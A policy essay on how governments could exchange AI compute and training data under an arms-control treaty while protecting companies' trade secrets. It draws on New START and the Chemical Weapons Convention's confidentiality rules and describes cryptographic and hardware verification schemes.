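# Protecting AI companies' trade secrets when governments exchange confidential data

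## What governments would exchange, and why companies hold it

An international agreement to limit or monitor advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would oblige each member state to tell the others where its large data centres are, how many specialised chips they hold, and what their operators are training. Such a formal statement is called a declaration. Arms control has relied on declarations for decades, but under the nuclear treaties governments declared things they owned. With AI, private companies hold most of the facts. These companies compete with each other and with companies in other countries, and they treat many of the facts as trade secrets.

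If the United States and China agreed to declare to each other every large training run on their soil, the US government would have to collect the information from companies, because no official in Washington has a list of these runs. In a training run, a developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of chips, often for months, to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learns. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the data centre Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a rival AI developer, as its user. To declare any training runs there, an official would have to ask SpaceXAI how many chips the building holds and Anthropic what it did with them, then send the answers to Beijing.

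A draft US–China agreement gives some idea of how much the form would ask for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, and would let runs between 10^22 and 10^24 go ahead only with approval and monitoring. The total number of calculations in a run is its training compute, and it comes from a multiplication:

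training compute = number of chips × calculations per second at peak × share of peak speed reached × seconds

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision calculations a second at its peak. At half that speed, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 calculations in about twelve days. Nvidia publishes the chip's peak speed, but the number of chips, the fraction of peak speed they reached and the length of the run are in the logs of the developer and the data centre. Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to check that the permitted runs use only approved training methods, which presumably means looking at code.

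### How the nuclear treaties sorted their data

The obvious precedent is New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that capped each side's long-range nuclear missiles, bombers and warheads. It entered into force in February 2011. In 2021 the two governments extended it for five years, the most its terms allowed (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022), so it expired in February 2026.

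Twice a year each side sent the other a detailed account of its forces, including the number of missiles at each base and the unique identifiers of individual missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, the public saw only three sets of numbers: deployed launchers, the warheads attributed to them, and total launchers. A total published without the separate figures that make it up is called an aggregate. Neither side could publish geographic coordinates, unique identifiers or site diagrams unless both agreed, though each could release data about its own weapons.

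This is a system of tiers, or levels of access that determine who may see a piece of data. The public had the totals, and the other government had the base-by-base detail. On-site inspectors could see things that neither declaration contained, such as the front end of a particular missile, to count its warheads.

The two countries negotiated the line between the tiers, and it moved from one treaty to the next. Under the *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* of 1991, each side could publish nearly all of the original database, apart from coordinates and site diagrams. When the first New START figures came out in 2011, the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen complained in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that they came to "just six numbers", three for each country, and called this a step back in transparency. The confidential exchange broke down after Russia suspended its participation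 in New START in 2023 and the United States responded by withholding its own data, but neither government could take back what it had already sent.

Exchanging missile data was simpler than exchanging AI data would be, because governments owned the missiles. Private contractors built the American ones, and START I gave each side the right to monitor the plants that made missiles for mobile launchers, to count what came out. But the U.S. government had ordered and paid for its missiles, and it decided which facts about them to classify. No contractor lost a sale because the Soviets knew how many missiles were in Montana, since no Soviet firm was competing for the same customers.

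### Who owns the chips, the sites and the models

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The tally covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon and misses some owners, so the true share could be somewhat different. Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) puts the capital spending of the 14 largest listed data centre operators at close to $750 billion for 2026, up from just under $450 billion in 2025.

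The sites are also company sites. The three largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle (about 1,037 megawatts), Colossus 2 (946) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene (824). By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

The difference between owning chips and using them matters for drafting a declaration, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five of the leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in units of one H100 chip: about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The error ranges are wide, and DeepMind's true figure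 could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. An honest declaration would replace that range with a single number that DeepMind's competitors would want.

All five of these developers are companies or parts of companies. The Chinese side looks similar. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that China would take around six months to catch up during an American pause, and the rival they had in mind was a Chinese company.

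Governments own little AI supercomputing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the private share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15. It gives no separate figure for armed forces, whose own machines are included in the 15 per cent unless they are too secret to appear in the data. The government and university share has probably shrunk since, given what companies have spent.

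The American military rents instead. Brookings (2026) counted 1,319 Defense Department AI contracts in 2026, up from 657 in 2024. In May 2026 the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called computing power a bottleneck and pointed to new agreements with eight companies to run their AI on classified networks, as reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an Army plan to lease land at nine bases to commercial builders.

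Renting leaves the supplier with considerable power. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes how the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts in February, after the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models. Toh and Mullins also discuss the Maven Smart System, a platform that US forces have used for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Taxpayers paid for its development, but the software company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military, whereas the Air Force never had to license its Minuteman missiles.

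### What a declaration might contain

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists what outsiders might check about advanced AI: computing capacity, location, the use of data, whether developers follow their declared protocols, and whether a system is used in a particular field such as finance or the military. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds the contents of the computers, since many rules would require someone to identify and test the model, data and code behind a run.

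| Item | What a state would declare | Who has the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Location, owner and users of each large data centre | The data centre's owner |
| Chip counts | Number and type of AI chips at each site | The owner, and the chip maker through its sales records |
| Power | Electricity that the site draws or could draw | The owner and its electricity supplier |
| Training compute | Total calculations in a run, perhaps with dates | The developer; a cloud provider could estimate it |
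| Training data | Sources of the material, or samples of it | The developer |
| Code | The programs that carry out the training | The developer |
| Evaluation results | Scores on tests, for example of help with building weapons | The developer, sometimes an outside tester |
| Model weights | The model itself | The developer, and whoever hosts the model on its servers |

Weights are on this list because some checks, such as repeating a safety test, have to run on the real model somewhere. But anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so handing them over would mean handing over the product.

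The UN Scientific Advisory Board also describes a possible process in which a developer would notify its own government, or an international body, before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. The government office that collects such reports and deals with the treaty body, usually called the national authority, would hold confidential files from several competing companies.

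### What counts as a trade secret

The most widely shared legal definition of a trade secret is in Article 39 of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, which binds both the United States and China. Information qualifies if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if the person in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. American federal law uses nearly the same test.

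This matters for declarations because trade secret protection lasts only as long as the secrecy does. A leak can end it permanently, and a company risks losing it by giving a secret to someone with no duty to guard it. Many of the items in the table would not qualify as trade secrets. Satellite photographs show the location of a building the size of New Carlisle, and OpenAI has disclosed how much power its computing fleet uses. Regulators therefore often work with a wider class, confidential business information, which includes trade secrets and other company data that they agree not to release.

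### How a secret could get out

Some of the risk of leaks is domestic. Anthropic's answers would pass through a national authority whose staff may later work for OpenAI, and a court or a freedom-of-information request might force the authority to release its files. Shared data centers make this worse, because an inspector's report on Colossus 1 would describe the business of two competitors. SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Google as well.

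The purpose of the exchange is to give the other government the data, so the harder question is what that government then does with it. It could pass an American lab's chip counts or training methods to favored domestic companies, and American officials could do the same with what they learned about a Chinese lab. The company whose secrets were passed on might never find out. New START had no real equivalent of this problem, because neither side's missile industry sold to the other's customers.

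A company's information can also become public, whether by agreement, by leak or by theft from a treaty body's computers. This does the most damage, because every competitor in every country then has the information and it loses its legal protection.

The last route is collateral inference, in which someone learns a secret without any breach, from data that its owner handed over for another purpose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that facts as basic as location or computing capacity could reveal more sensitive ones. Epoch AI's researchers, for example, used OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of power to estimate its computing capacity at 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Kristensen did something similar with the first New START totals. The American total was 882 deployed missiles and bombers. He already knew of 450 land-based missiles and 288 on submarines, so he could work out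 that the other 144 were bombers, which the official release did not state. He could not tell from the Russian total of 521 which types of missile were no longer deployed, because he had no reliable breakdown to start from. How much a total reveals depends on what the reader already knows, and a rival AI company would know a great deal.

### Four ways of handling the problem

No agreement in force requires states to exchange any of this data. The EU, the United States and China have adopted laws or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, but reporting to one's own regulator differs from declaring data to a rival state. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist.

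People who have considered such an exchange disagree about what data should cross the border. Some would follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which private chemical plants already report their activities and admit international inspectors. They would rely on strict confidentiality rules inside the treaty body. Others would leave the data with the companies and exchange only proofs of compliance, using cryptography and secure hardware to show that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing how the developer did it. A more sceptical group expects a rival state to exploit whatever it receives, and would not give it detailed company data under any rules. Others would publish much more than companies do now, because they think much of what companies guard isn't worth keeping secret and that no government gains a private advantage from public information.

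## The case for treaty confidentiality on the chemical weapons model

Private chemical companies have been passing business data to an international body since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used in ordinary products such as inks and pesticides, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, keeps track of civilian plants as well as military stocks. The case for a similar AI agency is that rules can provide most of the protection for trade secrets. A treaty can limit what data the agency requests and who reads it, and national law can punish officials who leak it.

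### Who would build an AI agency this way

The proposal closest to an OPCW for AI is in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, which came out of a workshop linked to Uppsala University. It calls for a new organisation that copies the OPCW's institutions, especially the way it involves industry. The paper examines 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with many members, an institution supplied the inspectors about 47 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, partly because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

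The same figures suggest that a deal between only the United States and China would not need an organization like the OPCW. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines the two methods. A technical body would collect the declarations, but American and Chinese inspectors at each training site would both have to approve any run above the monitoring threshold.

Others borrow from the chemical regime more selectively. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) would copy its annual declarations, audits and challenge inspections, which are surprise visits that one member state can request at another's sites. They would apply these to computing power, using data from chips and cloud companies' usage logs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they see a strong analogy between controlling chips and controlling precursors,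 the chemicals from which weapons are made.

The other common model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 proposal for a UN-convened International AI Agency by 2028, starting with talks between the US and China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also argues for such an agency, with inspections only at the largest clusters. Inspectors might only check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring.

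The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) couldn't take on the job under its present powers. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that it has 193 member states and considerable expertise, but no way to make a company in San Francisco submit its model tests for review. Sofi wants to require developers to give an outside body the results of tests that check whether their models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That would take new law, and companies would want to know how their files would be handled.

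### One declaration, from the factory to The Hague

Thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes, is one chemical step away from mustard gas. The convention sorts chemicals into schedules by risk and puts thiodiglycol in Schedule 2. A plant that makes more than a tonne of it in a year must report its production.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company reports to its own government, and each country chooses how to collect the information. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) compares the methods. Japan had manufacturers keep a diary in a set form. Denmark sent questionnaires. Sweden asked for the previous year's figures by 15 January and a forecast for the coming year by 15 September. Most countries could fine or imprison people who didn't report, and in Canada the maximum penalty was a $500,000 fine or five years in prison.

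At this stage the company should also mark whatever it considers confidential. Tanzman and Kellman advise governments to match these markings to the OPCW's own. Before officials release marked information, they should hear the company's objections and allow an appeal, possibly to a court. Some countries had already written protections into law by 2000. German authorities could use the data only for the purpose they received it for. An official who leaked it could go to prison for up to two years in Britain and up to ten in South Africa.

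The national authority combines the reports from all the plants into one national declaration, gives the file a confidentiality class and sends a diplomat to deliver it by appointment to a particular room at OPCW headquarters. Two staff members there check the diplomat's identity card and sign a receipt (OPCW, 2008). The OPCW asks governments not to send confidential files by email, post, courier or ordinary fax, because it can't guarantee that nobody has read them on the way.

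Two sets of rules govern how the OPCW handles confidential information. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention and restricts the organisation to the minimum data it needs for its work. The organisation's Policy on Confidentiality, which members last revised in November 2017, sets out more detailed rules (OPCW, 2017).

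The central rule is need-to-know, so seniority alone gives no one a right to confidential information. Each job has a written description of the files it requires, and the OPCW must tell a government at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see data about that country. Staff log each time they open a confidential file, and they store files under a code instead of the plant's name where this does not hamper inspections. They sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards.

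The OPCW then sends the declaration to the other member governments. Its Annex requires it to routinely give members the data they need to be sure that the others are complying, including initial and annual declarations. A government that receives a file must protect it at least as well as comparable secrets of its own, and must explain on request how it has handled the file.

### The three classes, and the papers that stay behind

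The OPCW's confidentiality policy places every confidential file in one of three classes, depending on how much harm a leak would do to a state, a company or the Chemical Weapons Convention.

**Restricted** covers information whose disclosure would be "prejudicial" to any of them. General reports on inspection results and routine confidential letters are typical.

**Protected** is for information whose disclosure could cause "substantial damage", such as unpublished technical information about production processes, general information about costs and sales, and inspection reports.

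**Highly Protected** is for information whose disclosure would cause "serious damage" to national security or commercial secrecy. It covers plant samples and their laboratory results, process flow diagrams, process settings, and customer lists showing how much each customer bought.

Declarations appear among the examples for all three classes because the government that submits one chooses its class. The class determines how people store, copy and carry a file but not who may read it, so the other members still receive a Highly Protected declaration if the convention entitles them to it.

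Once a government has classified its data, nobody can lower the classification without that government's written consent, and it lasts indefinitely unless the government sets an end date. Even unclassified data from a member state can't become public without that state's agreement. When OPCW staff combine several files in a report, the report must carry at least the highest classification among its sources, and a higher one if the combination reveals more than the separate files. This rule partly addresses collateral inference, at least inside the organisation.

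The most sensitive papers often stay at the plant. An inspector may need to see a process diagram or site plan, but the plant can keep it locked up and bring it out only during the inspection. The OPCW doesn't classify papers that never leave the site, but inspectors must treat them as Highly Protected. Inspectors also must not record secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. They may have to change clothes before they leave an area, or leave equipment behind, because a chemist can work out what a plant is making from traces of dust. But a government can't use secrecy to avoid showing that it complies. If inspectors still consider a fact relevant after full consultation, the government can't keep it out of their preliminary findings.

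### What happens after a leak

The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, must investigate whenever a member state alleges a breach of confidentiality, and even without a complaint if there are enough signs of a breach. A company has no right to trigger an investigation, so it would normally have to persuade its government to complain. Investigators may consult industry representatives, but governments nominate those representatives.

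If the preliminary evidence points to a staff member, the Director-General can suspend that person or cut off their access to files during the inquiry. The final report has a full version for the parties involved and an edited one that any member state can request, so that the inquiry doesn't spread the secret further. Serving staff who leaked face disciplinary measures. Former staff can receive a written censure, be banned from working for the OPCW again, or lose money such as pension fund entitlements. In serious cases the Director-General can waive the person's legal immunity, which allows prosecution in a national court.

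The Confidentiality Commission handles disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach, and disputes between two states that choose to use it. Governments nominate its twenty members, four from each of five world regions. The members try mediation first, and if that fails, they write a report with non-binding recommendations. They can issue a binding decision only if the two states in a dispute have agreed in advance to accept one.

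A leaker's government has more power to punish a leak than the OPCW does, because it has courts and prisons. The case for the chemical weapons model therefore depends heavily on national law.

### How American law protects a chemical company

Before the convention took effect in the United States, American companies' main concerns included losing trade secrets through declarations and inspections, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 addressed this concern. It defines confidential business information to include trade secrets, plant designs, operating methods, the quantities of chemicals a plant uses or makes, and sales.

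The Act exempts this information from release under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Officials must still pass it to the OPCW and other member states as the convention requires, and they may share it with congressional committees and law enforcement agencies. They can also disclose it if they decide this is in the national interest, but they must normally give the company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if it objects. An official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to five years.

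The Act also lets a company sue the United States over the actions of OPCW inspectors. The company can sue in the Court of Federal Claims if an inspector's actions amount to taking its property without compensation, and in an ordinary federal court for other wrongs. The government's stated policy is to recover the money from the foreigners responsible. Scher and colleagues cite the Act as precedent for imposing an arms treaty's obligations on private industry. An AI version of the Act could also copy its confidentiality rules.

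### The same steps for an AI company

The process would be much the same for a data centre. At a shared site such as Colossus 1, the national authority would have to keep the owner's filing separate from the tenant's, because the two compete. It would then combine both filings with reports from other sites, choose a confidentiality class and send the declaration to an AI agency.

The OPCW's examples give a fair idea of where each item would go, though nobody has negotiated such a list for AI. In the table, "training recipe" means the code, data and settings a developer uses to train a model.

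| AI data | Closest chemical example | Likely class | Where the file would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total chips in a country | General report on verification | Restricted | Agency and all members |
| Chips at each site | A plant's annual declaration | Protected | Agency and members entitled to it |
| Chips that each developer rents | Customer list with quantities sold | Highly Protected | Agency, perhaps only the national authority |
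| Training compute of one run | Information about a production process | Protected, or Highly Protected until the model's release | Agency and members entitled to it |
| Training recipe | Process diagrams and operating settings | Highly Protected | Developer's site |
| Model weights | A sample, but the comparison is poor | Highly Protected | Developer's site |

The chip register in Scher and colleagues' draft would be more detailed than a typical chemical declaration. Governments would list the location, type, number and interconnects of the chips in each cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update the list every 90 days. Interconnects are the links that let chips work together, and they could show a competitor how an operator had designed a cluster. The register would therefore probably need more protection than the lowest confidentiality class provides.

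The draft's protection for training recipes resembles the locked cabinet at the chemical plant. A report on a monitored run would include all the training code and data, but the technical body's staff could examine them at the training site under supervision. The site would log each access and guard against copying. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices.

Weights are the hardest item to fit into the chemical weapons model. If a laboratory leaks its analysis of a chemical sample, a thief still has to build a plant, whereas stolen weights would work on rented chips the same day. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body request the finished AI model and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Inspectors couldn't remove data from the site, so these copies would presumably stay there, but a real treaty would need to settle this. The safest rule on the chemical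 weapons model is to run any tests at the developer's site and never let the weights leave.

### When the government chooses the class

A developer might consider its chip numbers among its most valuable secrets, but its government could still send them abroad as Restricted. The company can't overrule that choice, which is awkward if it has fallen out with its own government, as Anthropic has.

Supporters of the chemical model can reply that governments usually want to protect their own industries, and that national law can require them to consult companies. Tanzman and Kellman suggest a procedure in which companies mark their secrets and can appeal before a release, which would give a developer some control. The notice period in the American Act of 1998 covers disclosures in the national interest but not the routine transfer of declarations to the OPCW. An AI statute could extend the notice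 period to such transfers, or let the company choose the confidentiality class of its data unless an official gave written reasons for a different one.

Even the right confidentiality class would not keep a declaration from the other members, since the class controls only how the declaration is handled. For a company, the information declared matters more than its class.

### When every member can read the declaration

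The OPCW applies its need-to-know rule strictly to its own staff but loosely to governments. Under its Policy, member states have an unconditional need to know the data that assures them of each other's compliance. The OPCW has 193 members, so a great many ministries could pass a file to a favoured company.

One response is to require less detail in declarations. Plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry produces in bulk, declare their output only in ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Governments could declare chips in ranges too. But a thousand H100s are enough for a run that the draft agreement would ban, and a range wide enough to hide a company's exact count could also hide that many chips. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by giving the agency the exact count and other members only the range. That would depart from the chemical model, and governments would have to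 trust the agency's calculations.

Another reply is to let fewer governments see the details. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council that oversees the technical body begins with only the United States and China, and the technical body shares information about declared training runs with those two. This would exclude nearly every other government, but American developers would worry most about China seeing their information, and Chinese developers would worry most about the United States.

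Governments would also have a legal duty not to misuse the data they received. The chemical convention already requires members to use confidential data only in connection with their rights and duties under the treaty. Punishing a government that broke this rule would be difficult. At the OPCW, the Director-General can take the matter to its Executive Council. Under the draft AI agreement, Council decisions need consensus between Washington and Beijing, so either could block action over its own leak.

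### When the treaty body can't pay

If an OPCW employee gives a company's process to a competitor, the OPCW does not compensate the company. The OPCW's Annex exempts the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff, and its Policy leaves compensation to national governments.

US law lets a company sue the US government for compensation if American officials or OPCW staff leak its trade secrets, and an AI statute could include the same right. But the company would have to show that the secret came from an inspector, which is hard to do if a competitor starts using a similar method. A leak from a foreign ministry would also be harder to bring within this right. Outside the United States, protection depends on local law. Tanzman and Kellman note that foreign companies usually get the same protection as domestic ones, which helps little in a country that barely protects anyone's secrets.

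Monetary compensation also works better for some losses than for others. A court could estimate what a leaked customer list cost a cloud company. The value of a leaked training recipe is much harder to estimate, because the recipe was valuable for being secret and would lose that secrecy everywhere at once.

### When inspectors leave for the industry

Inspecting AI companies would put more pressure on the agency's staff than inspecting chemical plants does. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI developers at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits employment to seven years, so its inspectors eventually have to find other jobs. An AI inspector would leave knowing several companies' methods and would probably get job offers from their competitors.

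Secrecy agreements last five years after an employee leaves. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so most of what an inspector had learned would be out of date before the agreement expired. Enforcement during that time is difficult, because a written censure and a lost pension contribution would do little to deter someone offered a $3 million salary. Criminal penalties would be a stronger deterrent if the agency waived immunity and the inspector's country was willing to prosecute. A treaty could also bar inspectors from working for the companies they had inspected, or for those companies' competitors, for a year or two, though the agency would then have to pay inspectors enough to compensate for the restriction.

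All of these replies assume that companies will accept the arrangement, but industries have reacted differently to similar proposals. The main American chemical trade association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft inspection agreement in 2001, citing the risk to confidential business information among its reasons. AI developers may have more in common with the drug companies, because their most valuable secrets fit on a disk.

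## The case for exchanging proofs of compliance instead of company data

In the chemical weapons model, a company's data crosses the border under rules that protect it. If the data stays with the company, only a finding about the company's compliance has to cross. Baker and colleagues give the most detailed account of how this might work. Companies would declare nearly everything, including their weights, code and training data, but only to machines that can process the material without passing it on.

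Inspectors who leave for industry can't unlearn the secrets they have seen. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that computer code is better suited to inspection. Both governments can read every byte of a program beforehand and confirm that it keeps nothing it doesn't need.

If governments could exchange proofs of compliance instead of company data, companies would lose their best reason for refusing inspection. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*, an essay from June 2026, gives the example of a cloud provider that claims not to train AI on its customers' data. A purpose-built machine could check the claim and reveal only whether it was true, so customers could take a refusal as a sign that it was false. This holds only if the machine leaks nothing else, and nobody has yet shown that such a machine could keep the rest of the data secret from a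 determined state.

### From a training log to a yes or no

The procedure relies on hash commitments. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, often 64 characters long. Changing one comma changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct a long file from its fingerprint. So a company that hands over a file's fingerprint can't later swap the file without being caught.

For a training run, the steps would be roughly these:

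1. During the run, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used between one copy and the next. Each interval is a segment.
2. The developer hashes the record of every segment and sends the hashes to the verifier, which could be the other government or a treaty body. The files stay where they are.
3. Once the verifier has the hashes, it picks some segments at random.
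4. The developer loads the files for those segments into a computer that both sides guard. The computer checks the files against the hashes, then repeats the training from the first copy of the weights to see whether it arrives at the second.
5. One message leaves the computer: "matches" or "does not match".

The segments to be checked should be chosen only after the developer has committed to its records. A developer who knew the segments in advance could keep honest records for those and invent the rest. The developer may worry that the verifier will steer the choice towards the developer's most interesting work. To prevent that, each side can share a hash of a secret random number. Both sides then reveal their numbers, which together determine the segments.

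Suppose a developer has falsified 1 per cent of the segments. A single random check misses the fraud 99 times in 100. For 300 checks to miss it, every one of them has to land on an honest segment, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The number of checks needed barely depends on the total number of segments. To be equally confident of catching a developer who falsified only 0.1 per cent of the segments, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks.

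The cost looks manageable. If the developer split the earlier example, a twelve-day run on a thousand H100s, into 10,000 segments of about a hundred seconds each, a hundred H100s could repeat 300 of them, or 3 per cent of the work, in about three and a half days. Storage is a bigger burden. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 10,000 copies would fill two million gigabytes, and more in practice because training software saves other numbers alongside the weights. Storing all this would still cost little compared with the chips.

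Sampling works less well against small violations. A developer who falsified one segment out of 10,000 would have a 97 per cent chance of avoiding detection. Baker and colleagues accept this limit, and think a rule covering 90 per cent of a model's training data is achievable but one covering all of it may not be. A treaty that banned a small set of dangerous biological data would need some other check, such as a search through all the training data inside the guarded computer.

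### Why a bare fingerprint isn't enough

A hash hides a long file well, but someone can recover a short number from its hash by guessing. Suppose a government sends its rival the hash of its chip count at one site, and the rival knows the count is below two million. The rival can hash every number up to two million and find the match in a few seconds on a laptop.

The government can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the chip count and hashing the two together. To test a guess, the rival would then have to guess the random number as well, and a 256-bit number has about 10^77 possible values. To open the declaration later, the government reveals both numbers, and the rival checks that they produce the hash it already holds.

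Digital driving licences already let a holder disclose some fields and withhold others, as *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026) describes. The hashes of the hidden fields remain visible, but the random values hashed with those fields make it infeasible to infer their contents. A declaration would need random values for every short entry, including the names of a data centre's tenants, because a rival could otherwise quickly hash a list of likely tenants and look for matches.

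### Inside the guarded computer

Baker and colleagues call the guarded computer a trusted cluster, and much of its protection is physical. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the chips so that it can trust the result. The developer's side controls the room around them. It can block radio signals with a metal cage, check people for storage devices as they leave, and measure how much data goes out. Three hundred yes-or-no answers take up less than forty bytes, far too little to smuggle out a model. But the answers could still reveal smaller secrets. About twenty well-chosen questions would be enough to determine a chip count of up to a million, so the developer also needs a say in what the verifier may ask.

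Harack describes a similar arrangement, a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The idea comes from *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the longer report that his article builds on. He points out that the verifier has secrets too. A test of whether a model could help build biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass. Both sides would therefore bring sealed material to the data centre. The developer would have to rely on the test program, which both sides approve in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest that this program could run the verifier's questions on the model without giving them access to individual weights.

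*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites recent work that measured and reduced how much information leaked in six bounded verification tasks. Daley doesn't think these results are enough when the other side is a state, and wants any treaty to require that compliance data be technically separable from secrets.

Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult, because AI chips round numbers and the same job can give slightly different results each time. An operator who cheated could therefore blame a mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), solves this problem for inference, the running of a finished model. MIRI is a research group that believes building very powerful AI under present conditions would probably kill everyone. The paper shows that the rounding is predictable.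 If the operator reports the hardware and software setup and how many requests the chip processed together, a software simulation of the chip can reproduce the output exactly, so the check is a simple pass or fail. Exact repetition is more work for training, which spreads one calculation over thousands of chips.

A more troublesome kind of fraud is a convincing record of a run that never took place. Baker and colleagues note that a developer might be able to forge intermediate results well enough to survive a partial re-run, and that verifiers would need further tests to catch this. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a small program that runs beside the training software and builds a chain of hashes as the run proceeds, which anyone can check afterwards with little computation. The scheme assumes that a malicious trainer controls the training script, data, memory and storage but can't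 alter or imitate the small program. That is a strong assumption, because the trainer owns the machine. The verifier also needs the model's full starting state. The starting weights of a run from scratch are random numbers and reveal little, but a run that continues from an existing model starts from that model's weights, which are the company's product.

### Finding the runs nobody declared

Even a perfect check of a declared run doesn't rule out an undeclared run elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore say the verifier must confirm both that declared uses of large computers are accurately described and follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

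For known data centres, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every information-carrying wire to the outside world and hashing whatever passes. The taps are glass splitters that divide the light in a fibre, so each side can read its share on its own computers. An auditor could later pick any hash and demand the data behind it, which the operator would send to a guarded facility for checking. An operator who trained a secret model would have to get it past the taps, and then account for the traffic if an auditor picked it. A gateway device would remove subtler channels, such as messages hidden in the timing of the traffic.

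The device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a fairly small amount for parts. Guards would still have to stop people from walking out with a disk.

Another approach is to measure electricity, which requires no access to the data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable, to measure the current supplied to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work. The recordings covered 23.4 hours in which the chip idled, trained models and ran finished ones. Kimpson then fitted a detector only to the permitted work, idling and running finished models, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows in which the chip was doing banned training,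 even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways.

The test also showed how an operator could defeat the detector. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records "permitted" work, the detector treats training as normal and can later miss hidden training without raising an alarm on declared work. The verifier would have to supervise that first recording closely. The 23 hours of current is also a small sample compared with months of work on a hundred thousand chips.

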